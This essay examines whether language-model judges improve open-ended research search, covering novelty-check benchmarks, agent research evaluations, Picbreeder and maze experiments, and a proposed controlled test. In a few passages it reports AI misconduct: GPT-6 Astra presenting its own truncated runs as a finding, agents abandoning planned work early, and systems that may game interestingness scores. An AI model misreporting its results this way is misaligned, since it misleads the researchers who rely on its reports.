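Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the novelty checks that research systems use to discard ideas in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (October 2026). A useful check must reject copies of earlier work and keep new ideas. To make the copies, they had a model rewrite 95 spotlight papers from the machine-learning conference ICML into 380 proposals that looked different. Each check then compared a proposal with about 20 earlier papers, including the original. In a second round, they removed the original, so the proposal was new relative to the remaining papers.

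The researchers also needed new ideas that had proved worthwhile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 proposals based on papers from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for proposals with at least one contribution that appeared in papers after March 2026 and none that appeared earlier. About 14% qualified, and they used 400 of them.

The seven existing checks came from systems that generate or grade research ideas, including both versions of the AI Scientist. One, ARC, compares words, and the other six used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge.

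| Novelty check | Copies rejected | Same proposals rejected with the original removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| ARC | 22% | 0% | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |

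Except for CoI-Agent's, the checks that caught most of the copies also rejected many of the ideas that people later published. Suppose a system proposes 50 copies and 50 good ideas, meaning ones that people later published. CoI-Agent's check would pass about 2 copies and 48 good ideas, raising the share of good ones from 50% to about 97%. ResearchAgent's would pass 5 or 6 copies and probably one good idea, lowering the share to about 12%. The check in version 1 of the AI Scientist would remove every copy, but it would also reject about 26 of the 50 good ideas.

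Those three checks all used the same model, so their results differed because of the instructions and evidence it received. Liu and colleagues built their own check, which breaks a proposal into claims and looks for earlier work on each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gives a verdict on the whole proposal. This check rejected 97% of the copies and 1.5% of the later-realized ideas. When the same model saw only the abstracts of the most similar papers, without the claim-by-claim comparison, it rejected 11.8% of the later-realized ideas.

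The test has some weaknesses. The same model wrote and judged the proposals, and an AI labeler decided which ideas counted as realized. Liu and colleagues set their own pass marks for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and version 2 of the AI Scientist, which were not designed to give a final yes or no. Every check also received a list of relevant papers, which a working system would have to find itself. An idea that someone else later published may not be important. Still, a novelty check is the simplest judgment these systems make, and several of the checks would have made a good batch of ideas worse.

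### When somebody carries out the ideas

Rating ideas before they are tested can also make a model's ideas look better than they are. Jiang cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which more than 100 language-processing researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than experts' ideas, but less feasible. Researchers have to run the experiments to find out whether such ideas work.

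In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported early results from InnovationEval, a test in which agents must invent a training method and make it work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the agents' methods with one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

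This was a hard comparison, because a published method is one that worked, and readers don't see the ideas its authors tried and dropped. It also covered only one human paper. A weak result could come from a poor idea or from a good one carried out badly, and a single overall score doesn't separate the two. Still, the result is evidence against the view that current agents can pick a promising direction and follow it through without help.

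*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a study from the same month, tests the choice of experiments separately from the programming, and its results are much more favorable to the models. Sherburn gave models eight research problems in AI development. The model under test chose the next experiment and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

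Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models. It reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. This estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and the true advantage in computing could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4 times. On this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly and steadily, doubling about every 15 months, so the models are mainly getting faster at reaching a given result.

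This is the best evidence that a model's judgment can improve research, and it comes from a recent model. The model judged how to approach problems that people had chosen, and a score showed how well each attempt was going. Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes the ability to pick interesting problems, which the test does not cover.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output in October by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment.

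One of the failures resembles what can go wrong in an unsupervised search. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these unanswered runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge looking for surprising results might well have kept that finding. According to Hong and colleagues, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that could be run.

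Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do this kind of work.

Models that grade text can also be biased toward their own output, a known problem that Liu and colleagues list among the limits of their test. In many discovery systems, the same model, or a closely related one, proposes the candidates and then chooses among them. Robin's developers avoided the most obvious form of this problem by having Claude judge hypotheses that an OpenAI model had written. If a search mixes ideas from people and machines, its developers could hide who wrote each one, but a model may still recognize and favor its own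 style.

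## Whether scored search could have found the same results

A model judge could have excellent taste and still be unnecessary, if a search with a stated goal would have reached the same results. Supporters of open-ended search think that it often would not. Applied to language models, their claim rests on four premises:

1. Some good results lie behind intermediate steps that look worthless on any goal a person could state in advance.
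2. A model judge recognizes such steps more often than chance would.
3. At least one result that a search reached in this way has passed external confirmation.
4. A scored search with the same generator and budget would have missed that result.

The generator, which proposes the candidates, is a language model in these systems. The claim needs all four premises, and evidence for one gives little support to the others. For example, the exit of a maze can lie behind unpromising corridors whether or not a language model could tell which corridor to take.

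### Steps that look worthless

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments are the clearest evidence that such steps exist. Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm in three versions, rewarding robots for stopping close to the exit, for novelty, or at random. Each run was limited to 250,000 robots.

| Runs that solved the maze | Closeness to the exit | Novelty | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
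| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the exit worked no better than rewarding them at random. On the medium maze, it worked every time but took about 56,000 robots on average, compared with 18,000 for rewarding novelty.

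The last row is more relevant to research. With two outer walls removed, a robot could always find a new place to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty search lost its advantage. A space of hypotheses is also unbounded, and *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that novelty search can lose its focus in very large spaces. A judge that could tell promising novelties from pointless ones would be most useful in such spaces.

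The other well-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, whose visitors bred a picture of a skull from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish. They kept each ancestor because they liked it, and nobody was looking for a skull. Woolley and Stanley then used the same software to try to breed six Picbreeder pictures again, with a formula in place of the visitors. The formula compared each candidate with the target picture pixel by pixel and scored it 1 − e², where e is the average mismatch, between 0 and 1. A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75 within 30,000 generations.

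| Target | Successful runs, out of 20 | Generations the visitors needed | Connections in the visitors' network | Average connections in the successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | 57 | – |

The visitors reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 in total, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. The formula worked well enough on an easy task. When the researchers supplied the right network layout for the simple pattern and left only five connection strengths to adjust, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better formula would have made the search for the skull even harder, because it would have penalized the donut more heavily for not looking like a skull.

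The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers picked their targets from the thousands of pictures that Picbreeder's visitors had already published. If the visitors had started again, they would almost certainly have bred other pictures and not this skull. Woolley and Stanley concede that even someone trying to breed the skull again would find it virtually impossible. They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting pictures, and that researchers should judge a search by the variety of what it finds. That standard is reasonable for pictures but less helpful to someone who needs a treatment for one disease.

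### Later attempts at the skull

Other kinds of scored search have since done much better. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the challenge with a quality-diversity algorithm. This kind of algorithm sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each, so a good picture of a donut doesn't have to compete with a poor picture of a skull. They report that it far outperformed ordinary objective-driven search at matching the visitors' pictures.

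In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull exactly using gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly, based on how each one affects the error. Earle and colleagues note that this method works well when the network's layout is fixed beforehand.

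These results refute the broadest version of the first premise. A search that kept whatever looked most like the skull could not reach it, but some other searches with the skull as their goal could. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) makes the related criticism that most studies compare diversity-keeping methods with a search that follows a single score, and few with a search that balances several goals. The 3 successes in 40 runs on the hard maze are therefore a weak baseline. A score based on walking distance through the corridors would probably have done far better, although writing it would have required a map of the maze.

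All of these searches also had the finished skull as a target, which nobody could have supplied before the visitors bred it. The replies show that scored search can reach an unusual result once somebody has specified it, which is useful but is not the same as discovering it.

Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, also point out that the network produced by gradient descent draws the same skull but is disordered inside. It splits one concept into several disconnected pieces and ties together features that should be independent. They compare this to spaghetti code with copied and pasted logic. When they varied the strengths of the connections, the Picbreeder networks were much better at producing meaningful variations on the picture. This matters because open-ended search depends on building on what it keeps, and a tidy network is easier to build on.

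Woolley and Stanley had seen something similar: even their successful runs produced networks with more parts than the originals. The length of the runs may partly explain this, because the software keeps adding parts during a run and the scored runs usually took hundreds or thousands of generations. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's process is better than conventional training, and each of their networks draws only one picture. It is an open question whether a proof or a drug candidate is also easier to build on when nobody was aiming for it.

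### Would a model keep the donut?

To support the claim, a test has to show that a model judge can recognize the donut's value before anyone has thought of a skull. Most tests of model judges use finished items instead. In AutoDiscovery's comparison of rewards and in the model-run Picbreeder, for example, the researchers measured how surprising or recognizable the results were, not whether the model had picked good starting points.

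Earle and colleagues traced the ancestry of two similar pictures of a car, one from the human Picbreeder archive and one from the version run by Gemini. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Gemini's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. People made larger jumps between unrelated things, while most of Gemini's steps were already related to cars. This is a single pair, so it can only suggest a difference between how people and the model search.

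In one version, Gemini chose which archived picture to start from and rated the results, while a program made every choice within a session at random. That version scored 0.082 for recognizable content, compared with 0.080 when every decision was random and 0.087 when Gemini also made the choices within each session. Choosing the starting picture is the decision most like spotting a useful intermediate step. On its own, it provided less than a third of the model's advantage, and it may have provided very little, because each score has an uncertainty of about 0.001.

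Research agents can also drop ideas too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents dropped one hypothesis after another, starting with the most ambitious, until they settled on the least promising approach. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. A judge that behaves like this has the same fault as the straight-line score in the maze, because it gives up on whatever looks bad at first.

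Researchers could test this skill with the human Picbreeder archive. One surviving dataset has 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry. Researchers could show a model pairs of pictures from the same period, one that led to something people valued and one that nobody built on, and have it choose which one to continue from. Random guessing would be right half the time. The pairs would have to leave out famous pictures such as the skull, because a model may have read about them.

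### Which scored search would have missed it?

Once a result exists, anybody can write an objective for it. An extreme objective would score that exact result 1 and everything else 0, which would make every discovery a success for scored search. Less extreme objectives can sound natural in hindsight. The only clean safeguard is to count just the objectives that somebody wrote down before the result appeared. The same rule must apply to supporters of open-ended search, who can always choose a poor score, such as straight-line distance in a maze, and claim that scored search failed.

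A strong model may also produce the result from a prompt alone, with no archive or judge, which would mean that the generator, rather than the search, explains the result. OpenAI's model wrote most of the October manuscripts from a single prompt per problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their swarms no scientific ideas, only a scope and a standing instruction to make real, correct and useful progress, and they found no major scientific error in the part of the output they had checked.

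Asking a model a question directly also involves its judgment. An agent that works for days keeps deciding which lines of work to pursue, and in these swarms a fresh agent reviewed every result, so the model's taste may affect the results even when no separate judge selects among them. A fair comparison would also give direct asking the same budget as the search, which could mean asking the question hundreds of times.

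The successes of scored search don't show that taste is unnecessary, because each one began when somebody decided that a problem was worth scoring. People chose the kissing number problem for AlphaEvolve, for example. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can't decide which hypotheses to consider, or recognize that it should start over, by optimizing a score.

There is some evidence on whether models could take over deciding what to score and how. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, which is much the same kind of work. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary doesn't give the number of designs, so it is hard to know how much weight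 this deserves.

The agent in Fujimura's study did choose its own question. It sent its top five candidates to a second agent without revealing its scores or ranking. This was a sensible precaution, but the first agent received only one critique and decided for itself which points to accept.

### A workshop paper and an eye drug

The AI Scientist's paper that scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold is a weaker case from computing than it looks. The workshop was about things that don't work, and the researchers had given the system that theme, so the paper's negative result was close to the stated goal. A search that kept experiments for their accuracy, however, might well have dropped it.

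The confirmation was also modest, since the workshop accepted 70% of its papers. The developers did not report running the same search with choices made at random or by measured performance alone. Either would be fairly easy to try, because the rest of the code could stay the same. Without such a run, nobody can say that the model's judgment led to the paper.

Robin's discovery of ripasudil has better confirmation, because the drug increased phagocytosis in human cells. A search using a sensible score could have followed the same steps. Y-27632 did well in the first round, so a search scored only on how many beads the cells swallowed would also have kept it and could then have tried related drugs such as ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme. A screen like the one Schreiter and colleagues ran could have found ripasudil without a language model, if it had included the drug at the right dose.

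The model's judgment is harder to replace one step earlier, when Robin's judge chose phagocytosis from ten possible mechanisms, because there is nothing to score until a mechanism is chosen. The team did not test drugs against the other nine, so it is unclear whether the judge did better than a random pick, which would have chosen phagocytosis one time in ten. The link between phagocytosis and the disease was also already in the literature, so a specialist might have made the same choice.

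Claude's agents found the enzyme they reported in September during a side investigation, which is closer to the unplanned route the claim describes. But the enzyme's function is unknown, and another biologist says he found it first.

### The best case for each side

Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune have argued for open-endedness for many years, and their case doesn't depend on the skull. Stanley and Lehman argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful its score is for judging the early steps toward it. Almost everything a laboratory could do this year would score zero on "cures dementia". Natural evolution produced flight and human intelligence without aiming at either. On this view, people can only score what they can already imagine, so a research program made entirely of scored searches would miss the discoveries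 that change what people think is possible. A search that keeps results because they are interesting also builds up a stock of parts that later work can use for other purposes.

Evolution is a strong example of what search without a goal can produce, but it had billions of years, so it provides little evidence about what such a search can do with a limited budget. It also supports keeping interesting things, but doesn't show that a language model can identify them.

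*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for psychology. It describes a planned system that would propose experiments, simulate how people behave in them and build theories to explain the results. The standard formulas for choosing the next experiment favor the one that best separates the rival theories. The paper calls these formulas myopic because they reward a distinction even when it teaches psychologists nothing, and it proposes adding a model that judges interestingness.

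They also expect problems with it, because the judge might reward showy novelty or the system might learn to produce results that are odd only on the surface. They would therefore combine novelty with simplicity, robustness and the ability to explain several phenomena at once, and test the best findings on real people, with scientists still choosing the questions.

Those who prefer exact checks can cite the results of scored search, which include the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified in November 2026, better arrangements of spheres, and programs that run in Google's data centers. Persuasive writing can't raise a score in these searches. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and METR's results are consistent with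 this. Newsroom America reports that training by trial and error has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. If so, the best use of human taste may be to turn vague problems into ones a program can check.

But Kapoor and colleagues plan regular open-ended tests because scored ones leave out so much of what research involves. They therefore aren't recommending that people stick to scored problems. The early results they cite are the two rejected papers from Kirgis and colleagues' study. The gap also measures what models do well, not where the valuable discoveries are. The second premise requires only that a model judge choose better than chance, which it could do while far below human level.

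The two positions could eventually converge if model reviewers can reliably recognize good research, because developers could then use their verdicts as a training signal, much as they use test results in coding. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewers were right to accept no draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Testing whether these reviewers can recognize good research would require giving them some good papers too.

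### An experiment that could decide it

Running the same search several times and changing only what it keeps would settle the argument. Searches through existing datasets would suit this well, because a program can test each hypothesis in minutes.

1. A team collects datasets that appeared after the model's training ended and locks away half of each for the final check.
2. Supporters of scored search write an objective before any run starts, and the team publishes it. They may combine several goals.
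3. The same model proposes hypotheses in every arm of the experiment, with the same prompt. Every arm has the same total budget, which includes the cost of the judge's own calls.
4. The arms differ in what decides which findings enter the archive and become starting points: a model judge, a random draw, distance from earlier findings, or the preset objective. A fifth arm has no archive and simply asks the model for findings until the budget runs out.
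5. A program draws the same number of findings at random from each arm's output.
6. Outsiders test these on the locked data and search for earlier publications. Specialists then say which ones they would follow up, without knowing which arm produced them.

The prompt has to be the same because asking for interesting ideas already puts some of the judgment into the generator. The final draw also has to be random because, if the judge picked its own best findings, the experiment could not separate its skill at steering the search from its skill at choosing among finished results.

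The required size depends on how rare good findings are. Of the answers that people graded in Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems, 2.5% were correct, on the intended question and new, so a yield of 2% is a reasonable starting assumption. Suppose that the judge doubles it to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

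= 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

findings. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yields, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The judge's arm would then have about 46 good findings and the other arm about 23. Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect.

| Yield with the judge | Yield without it | Findings needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
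| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |

These numbers need to be larger for two reasons. Comparing the judge with four alternatives creates four chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% threshold by four to compensate raises 1,140 to about 1,620. Findings from the same run are also correlated, since many share ancestors, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of findings per run and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 findings per run and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the original 1,140 to about 2,220 findings from 111 separate runs. Earle and colleagues had six runs of each version, and the long comparison in *OMNI-EPIC* had three.

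Even without these corrections, five arms would produce 5,700 findings for people to assess. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days to review one paper, and at that rate 5,700 papers would take one person about 70 years. Short findings would take less time. If testing on the locked data eliminated half of them, and two specialists each spent 15 minutes on every remaining finding, the reading would take about 1,425 hours, less than a year of one person's work.

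A higher yield in the judge's arm would show that the judge helped, but not that it reached any findings through steps that looked worthless. To test for that, the team could calculate how the preset objective would have scored the ancestors of each good finding. If scored search would have discarded any of them, the judge took a route that this search would have missed. If the ancestors all scored well, the judge only reached the same goal faster. If the judge and the random draw tied, the findings would be due to the generator rather than the judge's choices. The results would apply only to the models tested, so the team should repeat the test as models improve.

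Supporters of open-ended search could still object that yield is the wrong measure, because they hope for a rare and very important find. Woolley and Stanley remark that once is enough for nature. If one candidate in 10,000 were such a find, an arm of 1,140 candidates would have only an 11% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 candidates per arm, which is practical only where a program can do nearly all of the checking.
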